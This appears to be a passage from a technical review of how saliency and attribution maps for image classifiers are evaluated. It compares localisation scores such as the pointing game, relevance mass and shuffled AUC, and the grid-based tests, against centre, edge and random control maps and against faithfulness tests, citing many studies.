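The result was much more negative in an earlier round of the deletion test, which used the same protocol but a different detector. No map beat the random one on 100 edited photographs, and the detector classified 96 of them as real.

That detector came from an incomplete fix. The marketplace had stored its real photographs as WebP files, while the fakes were JPEGs, so the first model could learn the file format instead of signs of AI. It scored 0.9999 out of 1 on held-out photographs, but 0.7254 once the researchers had converted the fakes to WebP. They then converted the fakes in the training data as well and trained a new model. But only the fakes had been converted, so the conversion itself became a clue that a photograph was fake. The new model gave fakes in their original JPEG format a median probability of only 0.0004 of being AI-made.

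For the final detector, which is used in the main comparison, the researchers put both real and fake images through the same last conversion.

With the earlier detector, the deletion results were too noisy to show much. Attention rollout had an average advantage of 0.24, compared with 0.159 later, but its interval ran from −0.04 to 0.56, more than eight times as wide as the later one. Using 100 photographs instead of 200 would widen the interval by a factor of only about 1.4. The rest of the difference probably comes from the detector, whose score barely changed on most of the edits, leaving little for the maps to predict.

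The methods' failure to beat the random map therefore did not show that their maps were as poor as random ones. Two of 13 methods beat it on fully generated images, where the earlier detector worked better. But Kuturin and colleagues ran 26 comparisons in total, and one or two would likely show a clear difference by chance.

The better detector did not improve every localisation score. Compact region had a relevance mass of 0.402 on 368 photographs with the earlier detector and 0.268 on 200 of them with the later one. The random map's relevance mass was nearly the same in both runs, so the difference is unlikely to come from the size of the edits. A method that depends on the detector's score can apparently score higher against the edit masks with a detector that misses nearly all the edits than with a better one.

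### Edits that spill out of their masks

The masks record where someone asked for a change, but the editing tools often changed other pixels too. Kuturin and colleagues compared each edited photograph with its original to measure this. In the median photograph, 17.5% of the changed area lay outside the mask. In 37 photographs, more of the change lay outside the mask than inside it.

The amount depends strongly on the tool, with a median of 34.5% for gpt-image-2, 1.14% for Flux and 0.19% for Bria. This weakens the result for small edits, because gpt-image-2 made 78 of the 101 edits in the 1% to 5% group. The region ensemble's clearest advantage over the centre map therefore comes largely from photographs with the least reliable masks.

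In *TGIF2*, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) explain how such spill can happen. Some tools generate a complete new picture and then paste only the requested region back into the original. Others keep the complete new picture, which has subtle changes everywhere. Systems trained to locate edits can fail on these complete new pictures. One such system, CAT-Net, had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.87 on pasted edits of objects but only 0.04 on complete new pictures.

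If a detector responds to traces of AI throughout a regenerated picture, a map that accurately reflects the detector should mark places outside the mask, which will lower its localisation score. Kuturin and colleagues identified 15 photographs that were entirely regenerated, and removing these did not change the study's conclusions. However, many other edits also changed the picture outside the mask, to a lesser degree.

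The detector's best evidence may also lie along the boundary of an edit. Zhang, Chen and colleagues use masks only as a rough guide when they train their detector, because traces of editing tend to concentrate there. A peak just outside the boundary could be a correct response to the edit and still count as a miss in the pointing game.

For these reasons, Kuturin and colleagues treat their localisation scores as comparisons between maps on one set of masks. They offer the region ensemble as a way to locate edits, not as an explanation of the detector. They did not test whether any of the maps helps moderators judge photographs.

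They also did not test why the edge map scored highest in the pointing game. Half of the edits insert an object, and an inserted product may be sharper or have more printed detail than the table or wall behind it. The edge map's relevance mass of 0.252 is only moderately above the random map's 0.168, so it also marks many edges outside the edit, but the strongest concentration of them is usually inside it.

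The sharp detail could come from the AI tool, or the area chosen for editing could already have been the most detailed part of the photograph. The collection includes the original of every edited photograph, so running the same filter on the originals would help to distinguish these explanations. If the edge map peaked in the same places on the originals, its hits would not depend on detail added by the tool.

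## What a localisation score says about the model

The case for judging explanations by localisation assumes that a good classifier recognises a boat from the boat's pixels, and that a correct saliency map marks the pixels the classifier uses. If both hold, a correct map marks the boat. Researchers often also treat a map that marks the boat as correct.

That step doesn't follow, because a centre or edge map can mark the boat without using the classifier. The assumption about the classifier can also be false, as it was for the classifier that recognised a car partly by the road. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that an unfaithful map can localise well in such cases.

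A little algebra shows how much a single score leaves open. Let $r$ be the share of photographs in which the classifier relies on the object. Let $a$ be the share of those photographs in which the map peaks on the object, and $e$ the share of the other photographs in which it peaks there anyway. The pointing game score is then

$$ra+(1-r)e$$

Three very different situations give the same score:

| Classifier relies on the object ($r$) | Map peaks on the object when it does ($a$) | Map peaks on the object when it doesn't ($e$) | Score |
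|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

In the last row, the map's peak is unrelated to what the classifier uses. A perfect map has $a=1$ and $e=0$, so it scores $r$. If a classifier relied on the object in only 60% of PASCAL photographs, its perfect map would score about 60%, below the centre point's 69.5%.

If the classifier relies on only part of the object, such as a dog's face, a correct map can still score a hit but has a lower pixel AP.

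### A boat classifier that uses water

In *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), Bach, Montavon and colleagues compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL photographs. Fisher vectors are an older technique that summarises the small-scale patterns of a whole image in one long list of numbers. The two classifiers recognised boats about equally well, with an average precision over images of 77.2% for the network and 70.9% for the Fisher classifier.

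The network's LRP maps put most of their relevance on the boat, while the Fisher classifier's maps put most of it on the water below. Averaged over many boat photographs, the network's relevance lay in the middle of the frame and the Fisher classifier's lay at the bottom. A centre map, which uses neither model, would therefore look like a decent explanation of the network and a poor one of the Fisher classifier.

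An invented example compares two maps for such a classifier. Suppose a photograph has 100 cells, of which 12 show a boat, 38 show water and 50 show sky. The classifier's score for "boat" is the share of the water that is visible. One map has the value 1 on the water and the other has 1 on the boat, and both are 0 elsewhere. The last two columns give the classifier's expected score after cells are removed in each map's order, with ties broken at random.

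| Map | Pointing game | Pixel AP | Relevance mass | Score, 12 cells removed | Score, 38 cells removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water (correct) | miss | 0.12 | 0% | 0.68 | 0 |
| Boat (wrong) | hit | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The correct map does no better on pixel AP than a flat map, and the wrong map scores perfectly on all three localisation measures. Removing cells ranks the two maps in the opposite order. Hiding the whole boat leaves the classifier's score at 1, while hiding the same number of water cells lowers it to 0.68.

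The evidence that the real Fisher classifier uses water comes from the LRP maps, and boxes could not confirm that those maps were right. Bach and colleagues instead replaced parts of the image with random patterns, starting with the most relevant parts. The classifier's score fell faster than when parts were replaced in random order. This supports the maps in general, but not every detail of the boat maps. The researchers expected the Fisher classifier to do much worse on boats out of the water, but did not report testing it on such photographs.

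Many of the horse photographs had a copyright tag in the bottom-left corner, and the Fisher classifier's map put almost all its relevance there. Removing the tag from a photograph completely changed this map but hardly changed the network's. The two classifiers' average precision on horses differed by only about one point.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) compares the Fisher classifier to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions. It introduces a method that groups LRP maps by similarity, so a person can look for unexpected strategies across a large dataset without bounding boxes. This search is meant to find cases like a map that peaks on the copyright tag, which counts as a miss in the pointing game.

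A model trained on image labels can learn exactly the right probabilities and still not yield a map that outlines the object. The conference version of *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe et al., 2020) gives the example of ducks, whose feet appear in fewer duck photographs than water does. Suppose a patch showing a duck's head indicates "duck" with probability 0.9, a patch of water with 0.6 and a patch showing feet with 0.5. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water, so no map based on these probabilities can outline the duck.

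Trains have the same problem because they nearly always appear with tracks. Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, ask a person to identify the groups of image features that belong to such distractors, and then suppress those features. This improves localisation, but if the classifier uses the tracks, the corrected map describes the classifier less accurately than the original. Choe and colleagues, in their conference paper, propose changing the training data instead, for example by adding photographs of water without ducks, which could change what the classifier learns.

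### Networks that follow a known rule

Kim and colleagues chose rules, trained networks to follow them, and then checked whether attribution methods recovered those rules. They therefore did not have to infer a classifier's reasoning from its maps.

Kim and colleagues use images of 64 by 64 pixels, with white objects at random positions on a black background. Each image may contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, which gives 12 combinations. They label the images by a rule, train a small convolutional network on them, and test it on new images of every combination. Accuracy near 100% on all the combinations means that the network's labels follow the rule.

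Under two of the seven rules, the simple ones, the label depends on a single object, such as the large box. Under the five complex rules, it depends on several. One complex rule gives the label 1 only if both boxes are present. Another bases the label on the large box if the small box is present and on the letter if the small box is absent. For an image with a B and both boxes, a correct map for that rule marks the boxes and leaves out the letter.

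The main score is the share of a map's total value that lies on the relevant objects. It works like relevance mass, but the target mask covers what the network uses instead of what a person expects it to use. A map succeeds if the share is above 0.5, and fails if irrelevant objects get more value than relevant ones.

Under the simple rules, every method averaged above 0.5 except the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. Under the complex rules, most averages fell below 0.5, and even the better methods, such as integrated gradients and LRP, only just reached it. For each rule, Kim and colleagues also looked at the combinations that included both relevant and irrelevant objects. Under the complex rules, only one method, a version of LRP, succeeded on all of these combinations, and only for the rule that requires both boxes.

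Irrelevant objects took value away from relevant ones even under the simple rules. In the integrated gradients examples, nearly every object was highlighted whichever rule the network followed, so a user could not work out the rule from the maps. A Sobel filter would also highlight every white object on a black background.

The scores were lower still when photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background. With these backgrounds, every method's worst-case score was far below 0.5, even under the simple rules.

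The networks' accuracy shows that an irrelevant letter doesn't change the label, but the letter could still slightly shift the score behind the label, which is what a map explains. Some of the value that maps put on irrelevant objects may therefore be correct, but this seems unlikely to account for cases where those objects got most of the value.

Kim and colleagues use the name "pointing game" for any comparison between a map and an expected region, including tests of overlap. They object that such tests have "confounded the correctness of the explanation with the correctness of the model". For example, a network might recognise a baseball bat from the player and the glove. A map that marks the player and the glove correctly shows what the network used, but it gets a low score. One of the main reasons to use saliency maps is to discover this kind of reasoning, so the test is least reliable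 in the cases where people most need the maps. Kim and colleagues also object that existing tests usually assume a single relevant object, which hides the failures they found under complex rules.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses a simpler synthetic test, which places circles, squares and triangles over crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Its networks reach about 99% accuracy, so it treats the shape as the region a saliency map should highlight. If the backgrounds are unrelated to the classes, this accuracy rules out heavy reliance on them. But it doesn't show that a network uses the whole shape, since one corner may be enough to tell a square from a circle.

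### Maps shown to people

A map could also be useful without describing the classifier exactly. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 members of the public. Each person saw a photograph, a network's top label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Most participants also saw one kind of visual aid.

One aid was a salient-object map from a separate network trained to mark the most noticeable object in an image. The map did not use the classifier, so it served as a control. Another aid showed the three training photographs from the predicted class that the classifier represented most similarly to the test photograph.

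| Aid shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Accuracy on Stanford Dogs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal perturbations | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Salient-object map | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three nearest training photographs | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM was no more useful than the salient-object map, and neither clearly improved on the confidence score alone. Individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about 8 points in these groups of 30 or more people, so gaps of half a point are too small to be meaningful. The nearest photographs helped significantly more than either map. On Stanford Dogs, a set of 120 breeds, people did significantly worse with either the nearest photographs or the extremal perturbations than with no aid.

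These figures come from an artificial mix of images in which the classifier was wrong two times out of three. Half of its errors were on images that Nguyen and colleagues had altered to fool it. When they left out these images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet, the maps looked more useful. Accuracy was 88.8% with a map, 84.8% with the confidence score alone, and 80.8% for an automatic rule that accepted labels above a fixed confidence.

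But all three kinds of map, including the salient-object map, beat the automatic rule by roughly 6 to 8 points, so a map can help people judge a classifier's labels without containing any information about the classifier. People who saw the salient-object map also tended to reject more labels, which helped when the label was wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether well-placed maps led to better decisions. For 150 correctly classified photographs from each dataset, they correlated each map's localisation scores with the accuracy of the people who saw it. Grad-CAM on ImageNet had the highest correlations, at 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.22 for overlap with the box (IoU). A correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy. For Grad-CAM on dogs and extremal perturbations on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

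The experiment probably understates the connection somewhat. Some photographs had as few as two viewers for a given aid, which makes accuracy per photograph very noisy and pulls correlations towards zero. The label was also correct in all 150 photographs, so this analysis could not show whether a well-placed map helps people catch mistakes. The comparison with the salient-object map is stronger evidence because neither limitation affects it.

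### Training a model to score higher

A low localisation score can mean that a model relies on the background, and one response is to train the model until the score rises. *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides each training image into 50 regions and searches for a small set of regions that is enough to preserve the correct prediction. If the most important region lies outside the object's mask, training penalises the model for relying on it. Training also applies a further penalty to less important regions outside the mask that still add to the prediction.

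The table compares the results of this method with those of ordinary fine-tuning, averaged over three training runs. CLIP is a network originally trained to match images with captions. Saliency-Bench and ImageNet-S are collections of photographs with object masks.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, new method (%) | Pointing game, ordinary (%) | Pointing game, new method (%) |
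|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench | CLIP | 61.6 | 65.4 | 45.7 | 47.3 |
| Saliency-Bench | ViT | 53.8 | 58.1 | 49.3 | 50.3 |
| Saliency-Bench | ResNet-101 | 41.2 | 55.9 | 45.3 | 56.0 |
| ImageNet-S | CLIP | 79.1 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 82.3 |
| ImageNet-S | ViT | 79.1 | 79.4 | 87.0 | 87.7 |
| ImageNet-S | ResNet-101 | 70.3 | 73.1 | 86.3 | 88.3 |

Both scores rose in all six cases, but four of the pointing gains are 2 points or less, which is within the variation between runs. The clearest gain is ResNet-101's on Saliency-Bench, which Chen and colleagues confirmed with maps not used in training. Its pointing score rose from 40.3% to 46.0% with RISE and from 37.9% to 48.9% with Grad-CAM.

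A model's pointing score can rise without it becoming a better classifier. An earlier training method, which suppresses attribution outside the mask, raised ViT's pointing score on ImageNet-S to 91.0% but lowered its accuracy to 70.1%. Accuracy can also improve without training on maps. Removing the background from some of the training photographs gave ResNet-101 an accuracy of 56.3% on Saliency-Bench, slightly above the new method's 55.9%.

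Chen and colleagues also trained an agent that operates a phone by tapping on the screen. With their method it tapped the right place in 89.2% of tasks, compared with 84.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct taps reached 87.7%, while the agent's pointing score fell from 81.5% to 76.9%. Performance and localisation moved in opposite directions here, but all the percentages fit a test set of 65 tasks, so the differences amount to two or three taps and three hits in the pointing game. Each method also had only one training run, and Chen and colleagues treat the results as preliminary.

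They repeatedly caution that a higher pointing score does not show that the model causally relies on the object. One reason is that their training penalties use images with most regions hidden or a few regions removed. A network could learn to make low-confidence predictions when given only a patch of background, yet still use the background in a complete photograph.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) measured both properties after a different kind of training. They trained a network to identify three types of brain tumour in 3,064 scan slices from 233 patients. An added training objective, which did not use tumour masks, made the Grad-CAM map of a cropped or flipped scan match the original scan's map after the same crop or flip.

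| Measure | Ordinary training | With the added objective |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 93.6 | 94.9 |
| Pointing game (%) | 27.2 | 36.0 |
| Relevance mass (%) | 11.2 | 18.0 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole superpixels (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation scores improved, but of the three faithfulness tests, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion were no larger than the variation between groups of patients, so the safest reading is that faithfulness did not clearly change.

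The ordinary network identified pituitary tumours with 94.9% accuracy, but its Grad-CAM map peaked on the tumour in only 7.1% of slices. Grad-CAM may have missed the tumour. But earlier research found that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour, so some of those maps may correctly show what the network used.

Researchers can also test a model's reliance on the object without a saliency map. *Saliency-R1* (2026) does this for a model that answers questions about images and was trained with a reward for saliency maps that match the relevant region. Compared with the original model, the trained model lost more accuracy when noise was added to the foreground and less when it was added to the background. This is better evidence of a change in reliance than a higher overlap score, although the test used only one kind of noise.

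### Faults in faithfulness tests

Faithfulness tests also have serious problems, and control maps expose some of them. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues scored nine attribution methods together with random, Sobel and centred Gaussian maps, using 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. Six of their 14 scores measured faithfulness.

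None of the six tests consistently ranked all three controls near the bottom. Two versions of the deletion test ranked the random map well with ResNet-50. Another test, which checks whether the model's probability rises as more important pixels return, ranked the Gaussian map best on one dataset and worst on another. The random map may have done well in the deletion tests because it removes scattered pixels, which could quickly disrupt the texture of the whole image.

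The rankings also depended on what replaced the removed pixels. Stassin and colleagues tried black, white and two kinds of random value, and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's $\tau$. If there are no ties, the share of pairs of methods that two rankings place in the same order is

$$\frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

For pixel-by-pixel deletion, $\tau$ was sometimes below 0.2, which means the rankings from two replacement values put fewer than 60% of pairs in the same order. Unrelated rankings would match on about 50%. Deletion by patches was much more stable, with $\tau$ above 0.85 throughout.

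*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) shows that the choice of replacement for a feature's value can favour particular methods even in a linear model, $f(x)=\sum_i w_ix_i+b$. Setting feature $i$ to zero changes the output by $-w_ix_i$, so the best ranking depends on both the weight and the value, and gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are optimal. Adding random noise with a mean of ½ changes the expected output by $w_i/2$, which depends only on the weight, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal.

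Consider the case where a model has weights 1 and 2 and its input has values 4 and 1. Setting each feature to zero in turn changes the output by 4 and 2, so the feature with weight 1 matters more. Adding the noise to each feature in turn changes the expected output by 0.5 and 1, so the feature with weight 2 matters more. Both rankings are correct, but for different changes to the input.

In tests on ResNet-50 with more than 15 attribution methods, the deletion ranking changed greatly depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. The insertion ranking was more stable because, on average, about 80% of the insertion score came from images that the network represented very differently from its training images. The insertion score may therefore mostly measure how quickly adding pixels in the map's order makes a strange image look normal again.

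More realistic replacements can make the test worse. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A correct map ranks the snow first, but a generative model that fills in the removed area will put new snow there. The classifier's score then hardly falls, so the correct map appears to have failed. The same would happen with the boat classifier if the generative model replaced the removed water with more water.

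Picard and colleagues propose optimising a replacement image for each network so that the activations just before its final layer are close to zero. These images removed information more effectively than existing replacements and stayed closer to the training images, but the optimisation may not find the best one.

These faults are a good reason to report deletion results for several replacements, but not to use localisation instead. A deletion test at least measures how the classifier responds to a change, even a badly chosen one. A target mask contains no information about the classifier, so a more accurate mask would not show whether the classifier uses the water.

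*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) makes a related distinction between the features responsible for the correct label and the features that influence a model's prediction. A localisation score tests whether a saliency map highlights the boat in an image. Finding out whether a classifier will recognise a boat in a dry dock requires changing the water in the image or testing the classifier on one.

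## Test designs that discount position and size

Testers can make localisation harder by leaving out large targets, as the difficult subset does, or by scoring small and large edits separately. A centre map can still do well on the smaller targets. Other test designs reduce its advantage further, and some also make it harder for edge maps to score well.

### Rescaling against a control

The simplest remedy keeps the same test but reports a method's lead over any control, such as the centre point, as a share of the largest possible lead. Zhang and colleagues' best method with GoogleNet was contrastive excitation backprop. On PASCAL, it beat the centre point by 15.6 of a possible 30.5 points, or 51%. On COCO, it did so by 26.1 of a possible 72.3 points, or 36%.

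To interpret these percentages, suppose a method finds the target in a share $k$ of cases and points at the centre in the rest. If the centre point's score is $c$, the method scores $k+(1-k)c$, which rescales to $k$. Contrastive excitation backprop therefore did as well on PASCAL as a method that finds 51% of the targets and points at the centre for the others.

Rescaling against the centre point can understate how often a method finds the target, because real methods don't fall back on the centre when they fail. Suppose a method finds 60% of the targets and otherwise points at random, with a 0.3 chance of a hit. It scores 0.72. If the centre point scores 0.70, the method's rescaled score is (0.72 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or about 7%.

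Rescaling also magnifies noise. A one-point change in the raw score becomes 3.3 points after rescaling on PASCAL and 1.4 on COCO.

Rescaling scores against a control map discounts only what that control contains, so an edge map keeps its advantage when the control is a centre map. In Kuturin and colleagues' pointing game, the centre map scores 0.560, occlusion 0.605 and the edge map 0.650. On a scale where the centre map is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, occlusion scores 10% and the edge map 20%. With the edge map as the control, occlusion falls to −13%.

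### Shuffled scoring

Researchers who predict where people look in pictures changed the pixels that a map has to beat. They often score a map by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which plots the share of fixated points above a threshold against the share of other points above it. The AUC equals the probability that the map gives a higher value to a random fixated point $X$ than to a random comparison point $Y$, with ties counting half:

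$$\text{AUC}=P(s(X)>s(Y))+\tfrac12P(s(X)=s(Y))$$

Ordinary AUC takes $Y$ from anywhere in the image, while shuffled AUC takes it from places where people looked in other images. Most of those places are near the middle, so high values there no longer raise a map's score.

In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) scored several reference maps both ways on 300 photographs, each viewed by 39 people for two seconds.

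| Map | AUC | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for infinitely many viewers | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| One viewer's fixations | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Centre map | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Fixations from another photograph | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The centre map almost matches a real viewer on ordinary AUC and falls to chance on the shuffled version.

The same calculation works with target masks, with $X$ taken from the image's own target and $Y$ from the targets of other images. A map that is the same for every image then scores 0.5, because $X$ and $Y$ follow the same distribution over the whole collection. Fixed maps therefore lose their advantage, including the average masks that did well on chest X-rays. A flat map scores 0.5 whatever the size of the target, whereas its pixel AP rises with size.

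*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) used shuffled AUC to compare human gaze with the attention maps that neural game-playing agents produced, taking comparison points from other frames of the game. All the agents beat chance, but none was clearly the best.

### The cost to correct central maps

Shuffled scoring also lowers the scores of maps that correctly mark a target in the middle. Suppose the target is in the middle of 70% of photographs and at the side of the other 30%, so 70% of the comparison points are in the middle too. When a map correctly marks a middle target, its value there is higher than at the 30% of comparison points at the side and equal to its value at the rest. Ties count half, so the map scores 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65.

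| Map | Target in the middle | Target at the side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always marks the middle | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Always marks the target | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

A perfect map averages 0.71 and scores lowest on the most common kind of photograph. Large targets lower its score in the same way, because more comparison points fall inside them.

*Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) notes that neighbouring points on one object can count as both right and wrong. Discarding comparison points that lie on the current target would address this, and in this example it raises the perfect map's score to 1. But it also raises the score of the map that always marks the middle to 0.70, its score in the pointing game, because it removes the penalty on correct central maps that had brought the centre map down to chance.

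With shuffling, a map can score higher by avoiding the middle. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the target being in the middle of a photograph and 0.4 to it being at the side. Ranking the middle first gives an expected score of 0.45, while ranking the side first gives 0.55, because the target is more likely to be at the side in this photograph than in others. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020) warns of these "anti-center" predictions. *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention* (2016) shows a photograph for which a model got a higher shuffled AUC than the map of where people had looked.

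An edge map could still do well on the shuffled scores, because shuffling removes only what is common to all images and an edge map follows the content of each one. *A Locally Weighted Fixation Density-Based Metric* (2017) gives an example in which a centred blob scores better than the map from AIM, an early model built on low-level image features, on the ordinary scores but worse on the shuffled ones. This is only indirect evidence, since AIM is more elaborate than a Sobel filter.

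### Measuring a dataset's biases

Information gain discounts the centre without penalising it. It treats the map as a probability distribution $P$ over pixels and compares it with a baseline distribution $B$, usually a centre map, at each place where someone looked:

$$\log_2 P-\log_2 B$$

If the baseline gives a fixated pixel a probability of 1/1000 and the map gives it 1/250, the gain is 2 bits. A centre map identical to the baseline scores zero, and a map that matches the baseline in the middle of the image is not penalised there.

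Attribution maps are hard to score this way because their values are not probabilities, and many are zero. In Bylinskii and colleagues' comparison, a map of one viewer's fixations scored −8.49 bits, far below the centre map, because it gave almost no probability to places where other people looked. A tester would have to smooth and rescale attribution maps first, and the result would depend on the method used.

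The baseline also has to fit the dataset. In *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025), Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge trained a model to predict where people look and tested it on five collections of photographs. A model trained on one collection had over 40% less information gain on another than a model trained on all five. Training on every collection except the one used for testing still left 58% of that gap.

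They then gave each collection its own values for fewer than 20 parameters, which control the centre bias, the weights of small and large image scales, the spread of fixations and the contrast between more and less noticeable things. More than 26,000 other parameters stayed the same. Adjusting only these few closed 76% of the remaining gap, leaving about 14% of the original gap. The centre bias and the scale weights contributed most. About 50 photographs were enough for nearly the full benefit.

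That figure is encouraging for anyone building a centre control, because fitting a blob with a few parameters takes far less data than computing an average mask. But each of those photographs had fixations from several people, while a photograph in a localisation test may have only one target, so 50 masks may not be enough.

One of the parameters lets the model use less than the full centre bias. Kümmerer and colleagues included it because people look at the middle partly for the objects there, and the rest of the model already predicts those looks. Shuffled scoring does not separate looks drawn by central objects from the centre bias itself. An edge map could still score well after these adjustments, because they account for where and how broadly people look and do not test whether a map depends on a classifier.

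### The grid pointing game

The grid pointing game changes the images instead of the score. The tester joins four photographs of different classes into a 2 by 2 mosaic and computes a map for each class. The score for each class is the map's relevance mass inside that class's cell. Despite the game's name, the map's highest point has no special role. All cells are the same size, and any class can appear in any of them.

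A map that ignores the class is the same for all four classes, so its four scores add up to 1 and always average 0.25. This holds for random, centre and edge maps, attention rollout, and the salient-object maps in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. An edge map can score highly for the busiest photograph, but its scores for the other three are then lower by the same total amount.

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) used this test on ImageNet classifiers, and an extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), covers seven networks. When the researchers computed Grad-CAM and most of its relatives at the input instead of the last layer, the maps behaved like edge filters, marking edges in all four photographs, and their median score was below 0.25. The median can be lower than the average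 because one busy photograph may receive most of the total attribution. For example, shares of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 have an average of 0.25 but a median of 0.15.

The test needs no bounding boxes, and it doesn't penalise a map for marking the water around a boat, because the water is in the boat's cell. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether the classifier used the boat or the water. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) point out in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* that a method could get a perfect score by marking a single pixel in the right cell.

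*How to Probe* (2025) still uses the grid test on ImageNet. It leaves out maps without positive values, so a method's average could again come from a small part of the data.

### Cells that cannot affect each other

The grid test assumes that the evidence for a class is in that class's cell. To make this more likely, Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. Even so, one of their mosaics contains two breeds of dog, and the second dog raises the score for the first dog's breed. A map that correctly marks both dogs then loses points.

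They therefore built a version called DiFull, in which the network processes each photograph separately and each classification head uses the features of only one photograph. The other three cells cannot affect that head's output, so any value a map puts there is certainly wrong. They also put the same class in two opposite corners to catch methods that mark every example of a class, even those the head cannot use.

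Grad-CAM failed this check. It calculates one weight for each feature map and applies it at every position, so it marked both copies of the class even though only one could influence the output. LayerCAM, which keeps separate weights for each position, did not have this problem. Occlusion also did well, but RISE's maps were noisy because each random mask can cover parts of several cells at once, which gives irrelevant pixels some of the credit.

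Gradient-based methods scored almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence of their quality. The gradient in a disconnected cell is zero whatever the network's weights are, so even an untrained network's gradient map would pass. Guided backpropagation was among the methods that scored almost perfectly, although its maps look like edge maps and hardly change when the weights are randomised. An attribution method that draws edges only in the correct cell gets a perfect score, whereas a plain edge filter would average 0.25 because it marks all four cells.

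Rao and colleagues therefore describe a high score on DiFull as necessary but not sufficient. LRP scored very well in their grid tests, but some of its rules can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. The researchers show that one can rewrite a network so that LRP gives high values to pixels with no influence on the output.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Much of the difference between attribution methods in the grid test came from where in the network researchers usually apply them. Grad-CAM normally explains only the part after the last convolutional layer, while integrated gradients explains the whole network down to the pixels. By the last convolutional layer, the network has already combined small details into object-like features, which makes localisation easier.

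Rao and colleagues computed every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. At the input, integrated gradients put positive values outside the correct cell almost as readily as inside it. At the last layer, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the layer's activations both localised about as well as Grad-CAM. In the extended study, only LRP did well at every layer, and only with settings that strongly favour positive contributions.

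Smoothing had a similar effect. On VGG-11, the researchers blurred integrated gradients maps at the input with a kernel 257 pixels wide, on mosaics 448 pixels wide. The blurred maps scored higher than Grad-CAM's maps at the last layer. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores also rose from 0.34 to 0.80, so they tended to succeed and fail on the same mosaics. Blurring let positive and negative values cancel, leaving mostly positive values in the correct cell and negative values elsewhere.

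*Playing the Network Backward* found a similar result in the ordinary pointing game, where the leading methods' scores were closer together when all maps had the same resolution.

Given these results, it is risky to credit a high score to a method's formula, because the layer and the amount of smoothing can matter as much. A fair comparison holds both constant.

### Mosaics with two target images

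Fresz and colleagues used mosaics of four photographs, two of which show the target class, so an uninformative map scores about 0.5. They expected methods that mark general features, such as edges, to do badly. They also counted negative values, which should fall on the other two photographs. Specificity, for example, is the share of values on those two photographs that are negative.

The first two sets had predictable outcomes. One mixed tabby cats with sports cars, and the other mixed two similar breeds, the Bernese and the Greater Swiss mountain dog. Maps localised the class much better in the set of cats and cars. The classifiers could not reliably separate the dog breeds, so the low scores on that set do not show that the maps were wrong.

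On 10,000 mosaics covering all the ImageNet classes, the best method depended on the network. LIME had the highest average share of its positive values in the correct cells with ResNet-50 but came fifth with VGG-11, where Grad-CAM was best. No method did well on every measure, and none reached an average specificity of 0.6 with ResNet-50.

They also checked whether the methods rank in the same order on each mosaic, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random rankings. With ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 for the cats and cars, 0.71 for ImageNet and only 0.25 for the dogs. A few mosaics of similar classes would therefore be a poor basis for choosing a method.

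### Are mosaics too unlike ordinary photographs?

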